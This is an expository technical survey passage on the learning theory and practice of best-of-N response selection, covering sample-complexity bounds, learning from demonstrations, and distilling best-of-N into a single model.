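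Nineteen responses form 171 pairs. Each pair in the slate has the same distribution as a training pair, so the chance of misjudging at least one mixed pair is at most 171 times the chance for a single pair. The permitted error per pair is therefore 0.025/171 ≈ 0.00015, or about one pair in 6,800.

This is stricter than necessary because it counts every misjudged pair as a failure of the whole selector. If exactly 20% of responses are good, about 76% of slates of 19 contain three or more good responses, and one misjudged pair does no harm in those slates.

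In general, the permitted error per pair is ε/(k(k − 1)), and the number of training prompts has to grow in proportion to its inverse. The theorem guarantees success if m is at least a constant times

(k²/ε) · (d·log²(dk/ε) + log(1/δ)),

with d replaced by 1 if the dimension is zero. Leaving out logarithms, this is of order (k²/ε)·(d + log(1/δ)). Since k is proportional to 1/γ, halving γ roughly quadruples the number of training prompts.

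The theorem doesn't specify its constant, but a bound from Aden-Ali and colleagues gives an idea of the scale. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, it implies about a million training prompts for the example. Labelling all 19 responses to each prompt would take 19 million labels, but the algorithm uses only two per prompt, or two million in total.

The learner must compare more pairs correctly in a larger slate, so under this guarantee, drawing more samples requires more training data. A developer who knows γ can avoid this by comparing only as many responses as the formula for k requires.

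### Why the dimension has to be finite

Suppose the class shatters d pairs of responses, and d is greater than 4mk². Hanneke and colleagues build a problem on which any learner with m training slates often fails.

1. Flip a fair coin for each pair to decide which member is good. Because the class shatters the pairs, it contains a reward function for every possible outcome of the coins.
2. Choose the prompts and the reference policy so that each response is equally likely to come from any of the d pairs, and equally likely to be either member. Half the responses to every prompt are then good, so the coverage condition holds with γ = 1/2.
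3. The training slates contain mk responses, so they reveal the coins of at most mk pairs. A test response belongs to one of those pairs with probability at most mk/d. At least one of the k test responses does with probability at most mk²/d, which is less than 1/4.
4. At least three quarters of the time, then, the training data reveal nothing about any response in the test slate. Whichever one the selector returns is bad with probability 1/2.

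The error, averaged over the coins and the training data, is at least 3/8. So for some outcome of the coins, the error averaged over the training data is also at least 3/8, and the corresponding reward function is the hard case. Since the error can't exceed 1, the error for this function must be at least 1/8 on at least two sevenths of training sets. If the dimension is infinite, there are enough pairs for this argument whatever m and k are, so no amount of data guarantees an error below 1/8 with high probability.

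The gap between the two bounds is wide. For d = 1,000 and k = 19, the lower bound doesn't rule out learning from a single prompt, since 4mk² is 1,444 at m = 1. The upper bound for ε = 0.05 is about 7 million prompts, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Part of the gap comes from allowing many shattered pairs to share a prompt. If each pair has its own prompt, a training slate reveals only one coin, and the same argument works whenever d is greater than 4m. For d = 1,000, fewer than 250 prompts would then be too few. The remaining gap is still a factor of tens of thousands, and Hanneke and colleagues list the best dependence on γ, ε and δ as an open problem.

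### How much the assumptions matter

The theorem assumes that all k responses to each training prompt are labeled good or bad, but the algorithm uses only the comparison between two of them. Annotators could therefore supply everything it needs by comparing two responses, the usual format for preference data, as long as they can also answer "equally good or bad". If they must always pick a winner, their choices are arbitrary when both responses are good or both are bad, and the guarantee no longer applies.

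The labels must also be error-free, and the true reward must belong to the class. Alon and colleagues prove that partial classes of finite VC dimension remain learnable without these two assumptions, but the learner is then only guaranteed to do almost as well as the best function in the class. If that function disagrees with the labels on 1% of pairs, summing the errors over 171 pairs gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing.

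The number of examples also grows with the inverse square of the permitted excess error instead of its inverse, so an excess error of 0.00015 requires thousands of times as many examples. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) addresses how many examples this harder kind of learning needs. Purely random labelling mistakes might be easier to handle, since a learner could average them out, but the alignment theorem doesn't cover them.

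The coverage condition is easier to relax. The judge's guarantee doesn't depend on γ, so if a share ρ of prompts falls short of γ, the selector's error rises by at most ρ. That increase is still serious when the reference policy almost never solves a large group of prompts, as happened with the small model on GSM8K.

The biggest practical obstacle is computation. With d = 10, a one-inclusion graph on 31 pairs can have 76 million nodes, and with d = 20 and 61 pairs it can have about 10¹⁶. To build the graph, the program has to compute which combinations of winners the reward class allows.

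*Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (Daskalakis and Golowich, 2024) shows how to avoid building the whole graph. The algorithm relies on a subroutine, called an oracle, that checks only whether some function in the class fits a given set of labelled examples. To choose an edge's direction, it starts random walks from both ends, compares how soon they tend to leave the graph, and points the edge away from the end whose walks leave sooner. The number of oracle calls is polynomial, but the number of training examples grows like d³ instead of d. For large neural networks, the oracle's check may itself be infeasible.

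A developer would probably train a neural network as the judge instead. The tournament argument would still hold, because it depends only on how often the judge is wrong, but the theorem would no longer guarantee a small error. An error rate of one pair in 6,800 would also be hard to reach. In Mudgal and colleagues' tests, the ordinary reward model picked the response that people preferred in about 71% of pairs, although people also disagree with each other. Hanneke and colleagues report no experiments, so nobody knows how well a tournament with a trained judge would do compared with best-of-N using a reward model trained on the same data.

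### Open cases and later work

As of early December 2026, no published paper seems to have extended or disputed the theorem itself. Hanneke and colleagues name three related problems it leaves open.

In one setting, the learner would train on a single labelled response per prompt. It would never see a good and a bad response to the same prompt side by side, so training examples would no longer look like test examples and the one-inclusion argument would break down. They conjecture that the alignment dimension may still determine which classes are learnable.

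The learner could also write its own answer instead of selecting one. They point out that such a learner would have no tie to the reference policy. Hanneke and colleagues, a largely different team, study this task with other kinds of training data in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (November 2026).

In one version, the learner sees every correct answer to each training question. If the number of correct answers per question has a fixed limit, a suitable dimension determines which classes are learnable. The paper proves that without such a limit, no dimension determined by a class's finite subclasses can do this. The alignment dimension is also determined by finite subclasses, yet it determines which classes are learnable however many good responses a prompt has. Selecting from a slate is therefore easier to characterise than writing an answer from scratch.

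In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) let the learner return several responses and judge it only by the best one, so it doesn't have to make the tournament's final choice.

The hardest of the three problems is learning from preferences when rewards are real numbers. The goal would be an answer that beats a fresh draw from the reference policy with probability at least 1 − ε. If there are no ties, best-of-k's win rate is at most k/(k + 1), so even a perfect selector would need at least 19 draws for ε = 0.05.

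With real-valued rewards, there is no fixed line between good and bad responses, so the γ-coverage condition has no direct equivalent. The coverage coefficient and the E_M divergence measure the reference policy against a chosen comparison policy π*. Hanneke and colleagues ask whether a condition that uses only γ, ε and δ could replace them.

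## What if the training data show only one correct answer per question?

The judge in the pairwise tournament learns from slates in which someone has marked both good and bad responses. Most training data contain less information. A mathematician writes out one proof, or a programmer writes one working program, and nobody lists the other correct answers or any wrong ones. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage that teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions, uses examples of this kind, called *demonstrations*. Because they include no bad answers, a developer can't form the good-and-bad pairs that the judge needs.

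Theorists who study learning from demonstrations usually let the learner give any answer, so it is neither limited to candidates from a reference policy nor helped by them.

### Modelling the task instead of the demonstrator

The usual theory of imitation assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small known class. *Maximum likelihood*, the principle behind supervised fine-tuning, then picks the policy in that class that makes the demonstrations most probable. This works well if the assumption holds, but the assumption is strong because, when the answers are proofs, for example, it requires a model of which correct proof a particular person would choose, down to the wording.

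*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that the true reward belongs to a small class, and lets the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. Suppose there are ten questions with three correct answers each. A single reward function specifies which answers are correct. But a demonstrator might use any non-empty subset of the three answers to each question, which gives 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, possible policies even if every demonstrator chooses uniformly within each subset.

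Conversely, a class of N policies never requires more than N reward functions, one per policy, each accepting exactly the answers that policy might write. So if the demonstrator is always right, assuming a small reward class is weaker than assuming a small policy class.

It also fits the goal better. If every answer to every question were correct, the learner would have nothing to learn, but no amount of data would let it predict which answer a particular demonstrator would give to an unseen question.

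### How maximum likelihood can fail

Joshi and colleagues give two examples in which maximum likelihood fails with only two reward functions. In one, each question can be answered 0 or 1. The true reward function accepts only 0, so every demonstration is 0. The other reward function accepts both answers. A policy that answers 0 on the training questions and 1 on all others makes the demonstrations as probable as possible, and the second reward function accepts all its answers. If nearly every test question is new, this policy is nearly always wrong.

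The other example addresses the objection that the class of policies was too large. It allows only one policy per reward function, which chooses evenly among the answers the function accepts. For the example's single question, the first reward function accepts 100 answers and the second accepts 101, with only one answer, y*, in common. The second function is the true one, and the demonstrator always writes y*. The first policy gives y* a probability of 1/100 and the second gives it 1/101, so maximum likelihood picks the first policy, which is right 1% of the time. More data only increases the first policy's advantage in likelihood.

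The two examples show that a small reward class isn't enough to guarantee success for maximum likelihood, but they don't show that fine-tuning fails in practice. In the first, always answering 0 has the same likelihood, and a neural network would probably learn that simpler rule. In the second, a network that can put all its probability on y* would do so and be right.

### Voting with weights

A natural alternative is to keep every reward function that accepts all the demonstrations so far and return the answer that most of them accept. This eventually works but can be very slow. Suppose the class has 1,000 functions. On each question, every function except the true one accepts answer p, and all but two accept answer q, with a different two each time. The learner picks p by 999 votes to 998, which is wrong. The demonstration is q, which eliminates only two functions, so p wins again on the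 next question, by 997 to 996. The learner makes 499 mistakes this way, by which point only two functions remain.

Joshi and colleagues fix this by giving each function a weight that starts at 1. For each training question, the learner returns the answer whose supporting functions have the largest total weight, receives the demonstration, and updates the weights.

- If a function rejects the demonstration, its weight becomes 0.
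- If it accepts both the demonstration and the learner's answer, its weight stays the same.
- If it accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer, its weight doubles.

The learner gets no feedback on whether its answer was right, so it doubles the weights in the last group in case it was wrong. In the example, the true function's weight rises to 2 after one mistake, which produces a tie on the next question. After a second mistake the weight is 4, and q wins every later vote. The learner therefore makes at most two mistakes instead of 499.

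In general, the learner's answer has at least as much weight as the demonstration. Doubling the weight of functions that accept only the demonstration therefore adds no more than setting the weight of functions that accept only the learner's answer to 0 removes. So the total weight never rises above its starting value, |R|, the number of functions in the class. The true function accepts every demonstration, so its weight never drops to 0, and it doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes, its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. For a million functions, that is at most 19 mistakes, regardless of how many questions there are or how many correct answers each one has.

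The program goes through the m demonstrations once, saves the weights before each one, and answers each new question with one of the m saved versions, picked at random. A version's error rate is its chance of a mistake on the next training question, so the expected average error is at most 19/m, which is below 5% with 400 demonstrations. Guaranteeing an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ takes on the order of (log|R| + log(1/δ))/ε demonstrations.

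If the demonstrator sometimes gives bad answers, the learner can't rule out a function just because it rejects a demonstrated answer. Joshi and colleagues then use a gentler update and aim to do almost as well as the demonstrator. In the worst case, this takes on the order of log|R|/ε² demonstrations. Syed and Schapire's (2007) method could already achieve this rate with repeated passes over the data.

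The main obstacle is computation, as it was for the pairwise learner. The program stores a weight for every reward function, and a large neural network can represent too many functions for this to be possible. Joshi and colleagues expect that simplified versions might be practical, but leave open how to build one for language models.

### One full example against any number of demonstrations

The bound log|R| is infinite for an infinite class, so it is uninformative there. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke and colleagues determine which classes are learnable when each question has at most ℓ correct answers. They compare three kinds of feedback on training questions.

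- With full sets, the learner sees every correct answer.
- With yes-or-no feedback, the learner proposes one answer and finds out whether it is correct. Theorists call this bandit feedback.
- With demonstrations, the learner sees one correct answer of the demonstrator's choosing.

Seeing only one correct answer per question can matter a lot, as shown by a class of reward functions over three possible answers. Most of the functions accept answer 1 and either 2 or 3 on each question, and the class includes every pattern of 2s and 3s across questions. One exception accepts only 2 and 3 on every question.

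One full set of correct answers is enough for the learner to answer correctly from then on. It can answer 1 if the set contains 1, and 2 if the set is {2, 3}. A single yes-or-no question, "Is 1 correct?", works just as well.

Now suppose the demonstrator never shows answer 1, and instead shows either 2 or 3, chosen once for each question by a coin toss. The data look the same whether the true function is the exceptional one or an ordinary one that accepts 1 and the coin's choice. If the exceptional function is true with probability 1/3, then on an unseen question answer 1 is wrong with probability 1/3. Answers 2 and 3 are each wrong with probability 2/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/3. No learner can get its error on unseen questions below 1/3, however many demonstrations it has.

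This class has an infinite alignment dimension, so a selector couldn't learn it from labelled slates either. If the reference policy generates only 2 and 3, the selector can never return 1, but a learner that generates its own answers can.

### Why intersections decide what is learnable

When two reward functions both accept every demonstration, the learner can't tell which is true, so it has to find answers that both accept. In effect, it must learn their *intersection*, which accepts only those answers. In the three-answer class, the intersection of an ordinary function with the exceptional one accepts only the answer selected by the coin flip. Because the coin flips can produce any pattern, these intersections are unlearnable.

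Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its functions are learnable from full sets.

The number ℓ + 1 appears because a conflict never needs more reward functions than that. Suppose a group of reward functions has no accepted answer in common on some question. Any one of them accepts at most ℓ answers, and each of those answers is rejected by at least one other function in the group. The first function, together with one rejecting function for each answer, makes at most ℓ + 1 functions that already have no answer in common, so larger groups add no new kind of conflict.

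If the number of possible answers, K, is finite, a counterpart of the VC dimension determines which classes are learnable. It is the largest number of questions that can each be given sets of correct answers with no answer in common, so that every choice of one set per question matches some member of the class. The table omits logarithmic factors and constants that depend on ℓ.

| Feedback | Learnable exactly when this is finite | Training questions that are enough |
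|---|---|---|
| Full sets | Dimension d of the class | d/ε |
| Yes or no | Dimension d of the class | K·d/ε |
| Demonstrations | Dimension d′ of the intersections | d′/ε^ℓ |

The three-answer class has d = 1, but d′ is infinite.

### The price of seeing one answer

Even when demonstrations are enough, the power ℓ in the last row can mean that a very large number of them are needed. At ε = 0.05, 1/ε is 20, but 1/ε³ is 8,000.

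The power appears because the demonstrations limit the learner's error only indirectly. Suppose that on some question every answer is wrong under at least a share ν of the reward functions still in play. If we draw ℓ + 1 of these functions at random, the first accepts at most ℓ answers, and each of the others rejects any given answer with probability at least ν. The probability that there is no answer they all accept is therefore at least ν^ℓ. The demonstrations guarantee that such conflicts are rare. To bring ν down to 0.05 when ℓ = 3, the learner has to limit conflicts to one in 8,000 such draws.

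Hanneke and colleagues show that some classes need this many demonstrations. In a version with ℓ = 3, the questions are the 8,000 points of a 20 × 20 × 20 grid, and the possible answers are 1, 2 and 3. The true reward function has a hidden number from 1 to 20 for each answer. Answer 1 is wrong wherever the first coordinate equals its hidden number, and the same rule applies to answer 2 with the second coordinate and answer 3 with the third. However, a coin toss at each point picks answer 1 or 2, and that answer is correct there even if its coordinate equals its hidden number.

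If the demonstrator always shows the coin's answer, the learner can't infer anything about the hidden numbers from the data. At an unseen point, answers 1 and 2 are each wrong with probability 1/40, and answer 3 with probability 1/20. To get the overall error well below 1/40, the learner has to see a large share of the 8,000 points. Doubling the side of the grid halves the error but makes eight times as many points. If the examples instead showed every correct answer, the learner could identify a hidden number from each missing answer, and 200 examples would very probably be enough to find all three.

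This doesn't contradict Joshi and colleagues' bound. Once the hidden numbers are fixed, the coin matters only at the 780 points where answer 1 or answer 2 would otherwise be wrong, so there are about 2^793 reward functions on this grid. At an error of 1/40, log₂|R|/ε is about 32,000, more than the number of points. Some other classes with the same dimension need only about 1/ε demonstrations.

For free-form text, ℓ is extremely large because a proof can be reworded in very many ways and still be correct. This makes a bound containing ε^ℓ useless, but the log|R| bound doesn't depend on ℓ.

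Hanneke and colleagues construct a sequence of unlearnable classes to prove that no dimension determined by finite subclasses works without a limit on the number of correct answers. In the j-th class, each question in a certain group has j + 2 possible answers, exactly one of which is wrong. The learner can't predict which one, but a random guess fails with probability only 1/(j + 2). Combining a finite piece of each class gives a learnable class, because guessing is good enough for all but the first few groups, and the finite pieces leave little to learn about those.

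A dimension of the proposed kind would have to be infinite for each original class. One could then choose the j-th piece to have dimension at least j, so the learnable combination would also have infinite dimension. The argument works for full sets as well as demonstrations.

### Being judged on the best of several attempts

Many code and maths benchmarks use *pass@k*, which lets a model submit k answers and counts the question as solved if any is correct. Joshi and colleagues show that, with flawless demonstrations, allowing k attempts reduces the maximum number of mistakes from log₂|R| to log|R|/log(k + 1), where |R| is the number of reward functions. With a million reward functions and nine attempts, the maximum falls from 19 to 6.

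The gain is larger when the demonstrator is fallible. In September 2026, Chakraborty and Ma proved that learning to match such a demonstrator with one attempt takes on the order of

(log|R| + log(1/δ))/ε²

demonstrations in the worst case. With any k ≥ 2, it takes on the order of

(log|R|/log k + log(1/δ))/ε.

At ε = 0.01, replacing 1/ε² by 1/ε is a hundredfold saving before constants, and most of it comes from the second attempt.

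The explanation uses a question with two possible answers, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct one 52% of the time. A learner with one attempt has to work out which answer is more common, and it needs about 1,700 demonstrations for the majority answer to be correct 95% of the time. A learner with two attempts needs no data, because it can return both answers and only has to include the correct one, not identify it.

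The general algorithm is another weighted vote. For yes-or-no rewards, it works as follows.

1. Choose the answer that the largest weight of reward functions accepts. Then choose the answer that gains the most weight among functions that have rejected every answer so far, and continue until there are k answers.
2. After seeing the demonstration, multiply a function's weight by 1 + k/4 if it accepts the demonstration but none of the k answers.
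3. Multiply its weight by 3/4 if it accepts at least one of the k answers but not the demonstration.

No weight drops to 0, since the demonstration may be wrong. The total weight never rises. Each of the k choices gained at least as much weight as the demonstration would have, so the functions in step 3 have at least k times as much weight as those in step 2.

For the true reward function, step 2 applies when the demonstrator beats the learner, and step 3 applies when the learner beats the demonstrator. With k = 2, one loss and one win for the learner multiply this function's weight by 3/2 × 3/4 = 9/8. The weight can't exceed |R|, so the learner's deficit can't keep growing. With a million reward functions, the learner never falls more than 34 questions behind the demonstrator, however long the sequence is. With k = 1, one loss and one win multiply the weight by 5/4 × 3/4 = 15/16. Equal numbers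 of losses and wins then shrink the weight, which leaves room for more losses, so the deficit can keep growing.

Chakraborty and Ma also consider a stricter test, in which one learned policy must match the demonstrator under every reward function in the class at once. The improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε still holds, but when ε is small compared with 1/k, raising k further may no longer help.

These guarantees compare the best of the learner's k answers with a single answer from the demonstrator, so someone or something still has to identify the best one. A proof checker or a user comparing two drafts can do that. Without either, a program that must return one answer in the two-answer example faces the original problem again. Chakraborty and Ma leave open how much worse the results would be with an imperfect verifier. Their learner also chooses its k answers as a set, and they don't know whether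 k independent samples from one policy, as in best-of-N, would do as well.

### What each kind of feedback buys

*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) compares three kinds of feedback for a learner that answers questions one at a time. After each answer, the learner sees a demonstration, a demonstration and whether its own answer was correct, or the full set of correct answers. If the true reward function is in the class, each kind of feedback has its own dimension, which equals the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case. Unlike log|R|, these dimensions can be finite for infinite classes.

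The kinds of feedback differ far more when no function in the class is exactly right. Suppose the same question, with three possible answers, is asked repeatedly, and the class has three reward functions that accept {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2}. If one of them is right, the learner makes at most one mistake under any of the three kinds of feedback, because it can repeat the first demonstration.

Suppose the demonstrations are 1, 2 and 3 at random, equally often. Perhaps 2 and 3 are both correct whenever the demonstration is 2 or 3, and only 1 is correct when the demonstration is 1. The function that accepts {2, 3} then gets the set wrong a third of the time. But the demonstrations would look the same if 2 or 3, rather than 1, were the answer that is only ever correct by itself. A learner that guesses at random is wrong 4/9 of the time, 1/9 more often than the best function. Pour and colleagues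 prove that no learner can do better in the worst case.

| Feedback after each answer | Extra mistakes over T rounds, compared with the best function |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | At least T/9 |
| Demonstration, and whether the learner's answer was correct | At most of order √(T·log T) |
| Full set | At most log₂3 ≈ 1.6 |

A learner that sees only demonstrations therefore expects at least 1,000 extra mistakes over 9,000 rounds in the worst case, while one that sees full sets of correct answers expects fewer than two. Telling the learner whether its own answer was correct is enough to make the extra mistakes per round shrink towards zero.

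Nobody can list every correct proof, program or essay for a question, so complete sets of correct answers are mostly a theoretical ideal. But developers can often check the model's own answers with tests, proof checkers or user feedback. They can then pair a rejected answer with the demonstration and train a pairwise judge on the two.

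## When is it better to train the improvement into the weights?

Best-of-N generates N responses for every query. A developer can instead train the model once, until its single response is about as good as the one Best-of-N would have selected. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) calls this amortising the search, because the developer spreads the compute used for training over all later queries.

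### The break-even point

Let one unit be the compute needed to write and score one response. Best-of-N uses N units per query and a trained model uses about 1, so a training run that uses T units saves compute overall after T/(N − 1) queries. To estimate T, we assume the following, with sample counts of the size that *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) used for small models.

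- The developer draws and scores 200 reference responses for each of 5,000 training prompts, which costs 1,000,000 units.
- Reinforcement learning runs for 10,000 episodes at 10 units each, or 100,000 units. The price per episode is a guess.
- The trained model's single response is as good as best-of-N's.

Training then uses less total compute after about 367,000 queries if N = 4, 73,000 if N = 16 and 11,000 if N = 100. A service with a million queries a day would reach these totals within hours, while a researcher running a few benchmarks never would. Most of the training compute goes to generating the reference responses. Amini and colleagues found that 32 per prompt remained competitive with larger numbers, and using 32 would lower the threshold for N = 16 to about 17,000 queries.

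The weakest assumption is that the trained model matches best-of-N in quality. If it only matches best-of-4, it should be compared with best-of-4, even if the developer had a larger N in mind. The count also restarts whenever the reward changes, because the trained model then needs retraining, as *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out.

### Distilling best-of-N into one model

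*Distillation* means training a model to reproduce the output of another model or procedure. Let F(y) again be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than y. If there are no ties and every response is improbable, best-of-N returns y with probability close to

N · π_ref(y|x) · F(y)^(N−1).

Since F^(N−1) = exp((N−1)·log F), the best-of-N distribution is the tilted distribution for the reward log F, with β = 1/(N−1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that this distribution achieves essentially the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. The reward log F is 0 for the top response, −0.7 for the median one and −4.6 at the bottom 1%, so bad responses score much further below the median than excellent ones score above it.

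Three methods from 2024 train a policy π to imitate this distribution, here called π_BoN: variational best-of-N (Amini and colleagues), best-of-N distillation (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, in *BOND*), and BoNBoN (Gui and colleagues).

| Method | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the winners | KL(π_BoN, π) |
| Variational best-of-N | KL(π, π_BoN) |
| BOND | A weighted average of the two |
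| BoNBoN | The negative log-probability of the best sample, plus a penalty on the gap between best and worst |

KL(π_BoN, π) is large if the model rarely writes something that best-of-N often returns. Minimising it makes the model cover all of those responses, sometimes along with poor ones in between. KL(π, π_BoN) is large if the model writes something that best-of-N almost never returns, so minimising it keeps the model to safe choices and may drop some good responses. In a summarisation test with N = 8, BOND trained on an equal mixture of the two divergences and reduced both.

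BoNBoN also learns from the worst sample. Under exact best-of-N, the log-ratio log(π_BoN/π_ref) is on average (N−1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1)) higher for the best of N reference samples than for the worst. For N = 8 this gap is about 18 nats, and the penalty pushes the trained model towards it.

BOND can reach a large N by training the model to imitate best-of-2 over several rounds. Choosing the better of two responses, each already the better of two, gives the best of four, so M perfect rounds are equivalent to best-of-2^M. The practical version, J-BOND, keeps an "anchor" model whose weights are a moving average of the trained model's.

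1. For each prompt, draw one response from the current model and two from the anchor.
2. Train the model to imitate the better of the anchor's two responses.
3. If the model's own response scores below both, give it a reward of −log 16. Otherwise give it 0.

A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4 = −log 2, which equals log F at the median.

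On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND earned more reward for a given KL divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning did at any of four penalty strengths. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that a reward based on ranks is harder to hack, but best-of-N already uses only ranks and still suffers from reward hacking. In the blind-spot example, best-of-N is no better than a single draw by about N = 3,000, so twelve perfect rounds (N = 4,096) would be too many. J-BOND has no fixed N, so the developer has to decide when to stop.

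Best-of-N beat every method trained to imitate it in Amini and colleagues' tests. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with N = 100, and used a larger reward model only for grading. Best-of-N scored highest at every sampling temperature. Variational best-of-N came closest, and clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning at low temperatures. In a separate test on film reviews, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs best-of-N selected gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

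*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes a successor called WIND that skips the repeated rounds. The rounds converge to the equilibrium of a game between policies, and WIND solves for that equilibrium directly. The equilibrium is a tilted distribution in which each response's reward is its win rate against the trained policy itself.

### Few-step image generators

Some recent image generators need only one to eight steps to make an image, so generating hundreds of images to choose from gives up their main advantage, speed. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference*, instead train such generators towards the tilted distribution. Their method, FAV, needs samples from the generator and the reference policy but no probabilities from either.

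1. Turn a batch of random noise into images, and take a second batch of images from the reference policy.
2. Compute a small move for each generated image. It combines a pull towards nearby reference images, a push in the direction that raises the reward, and a push away from the other generated images.
3. Train the generator to turn the same noise into the moved image.

The push away from other images keeps the generator from producing the same high-reward image every time. For images, the program computes the moves on features from a pretrained network, because distances between raw pixels measure similarity poorly. The pull towards the reference policy is estimated from a finite number of samples, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate can be inaccurate for high-dimensional data.

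FAV was compared with best-of-256 and with ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise by following the reward's gradient. All three methods optimised the same aesthetic score, and the other scores were used to check for reward hacking.

| Method | Time | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Variety (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-256 | 28.6 s | 5.68 | 26.23 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| ReNO, 50 steps | 17.9 s | 6.52 | 26.01 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
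| FAV | 0.1 s | 6.61 | 26.01 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The original generator had an aesthetic score of 4.80, so FAV gained about twice as much as best-of-256. Its images were somewhat less varied, though, and its score on HPSv2, a model of human preference, ended slightly below the original 26.14. The test also favoured FAV because Lee and colleagues trained and tested it on the same 32 image classes, whereas best-of-256 works on any class without preparation. If we assume that training took 100 hours on the same hardware, FAV would take less total time than best-of-256 after about 12,600 images.

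### When the trained copy falls short

In robotics experiments, *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) used the same learned estimate of how much future reward an action will bring either to pick the best of N sampled actions or to train a policy that outputs one action directly. On one task, both methods eventually succeeded 96% of the time, but the trained policy learned more slowly. On a harder task, best-of-N reached 91%, and the researchers found no training setting that worked. On a puzzle task, the trained policies peaked at about 30% and then declined, while best-of-N kept improving to 40%.

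*FASTER* (2026) also found that distilling best-of-N did substantially worse than learning to filter the candidates. It attributes this to the value estimate, which keeps changing while the policy tries to imitate the choices based on it. That explanation wouldn't apply to a language model trained on a reward model that no longer changes.

In Lee and colleagues' robotics experiments, by contrast, FAV's average success rate over 56 tasks was 54%, compared with 34% for a method that selects among 32 or 64 sampled actions. However, each method learned its own value estimates, so the gap isn't due to selection alone. For language models, Hosseini and colleagues report that their selection methods converge to the performance of fine-tuned models on three datasets.

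Theory suggests that the answer depends on whether the model can represent the task. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman et al., 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning on n correct answers with best-of-N using a reward model trained on n scored samples. If the model class contains the exact rule for writing correct answers, the error bound for fine-tuning grows only with the logarithm of the answer's length. For best-of-N, the error can grow in proportion to the length when only the final token counts. For a 1,000-token answer, these factors are about 7 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

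If the model class doesn't contain the rule, fine-tuning can fail completely. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case in which the fine-tuned model always gets the final token wrong, although another model in the class always gets it right. Fine-tuning counts errors on every token equally, so it can select a model that is accurate everywhere except at the end. Best-of-N with a good enough reward model avoids this because it learns from the score itself. Somerstep and colleagues expect fine-tuning to improve relative to best-of-N as models become more expressive.

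### Training a model that will be sampled N times

Laboratories have documented best-of-N mostly as a tool for building models. Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that J-BOND was used to fine-tune the open models Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. Amini and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 report as an example of using best-of-N to create fine-tuning data, and Somerstep and colleagues list OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepSeek's models as other examples of its use. These reports don't establish how often today's products use a scoring model to choose among parallel responses. However, in the Google paper *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) write that developers rarely use an aligned model without some inference-time procedure.

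If best-of-N will run at deployment, ordinary training optimizes the wrong objective, because it targets the quality of a single draw. Suppose policy A always writes a response better than 70% of the reference policy's, while policy B writes one better than 95% half the time and one better than only 30% otherwise. With single draws, A beats the reference policy 70% of the time and B 62.5%. If the reference policy and its opponent both use best-of-4, B wins 76% of the time and A only 24%, because A's responses are all equally good and drawing four doesn't improve its best one.

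InfAlign corrects for this by changing the reward and leaving the training algorithm alone.

1. Draw 100 reference responses to each training prompt, and replace every reward by u, the share of them that the response beats, with ties counted as half.
2. Transform u to suit the procedure. For best-of-4, the new reward is exp(10u).
3. Run ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the new reward.

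Moving a response from u = 0.9 to 1 then raises the reward about 55 times as much as moving it from 0.5 to 0.6. This suits best-of-4, which will probably discard a mediocre response anyway. Balashankar and colleagues prove that for any inference-time procedure, some transformed reward is optimal. For best-of-N without ties, a transformation's results don't depend on the language model or the reward model, so they could search for a good transformation by simulation before training.

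In tests with Google's PaLM 2, InfAlign raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarisation, compared with the best alternative. The judge was a larger reward model that agrees with human preferences about 77% of the time. With only the first step, training on u did about as well as GRPO for single responses, and both came close to best-of-N's trade-off between win rate and KL divergence.

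Other methods include the selection step in training. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) draws n responses, considers every group of k among them, and credits each response with the highest reward in each group it belongs to. A response can therefore earn credit for being different, as long as some response in the group is good. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives similar training weights for several inference-time strategies, including best-of-N.

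### A selector that anyone with the weights can remove

Suppose 1% of a model's responses to some prompt are harmful and a perfect safety scorer picks the best of four. A harmful response gets through only if all four are harmful, which happens once in 100 million queries. Anyone who holds the weights can skip the scorer and get harmful responses at the original rate of one in 100. This weakness matters most when the weights are released openly or stolen. In a hosted service, the provider runs the scorer and users can't switch it off.

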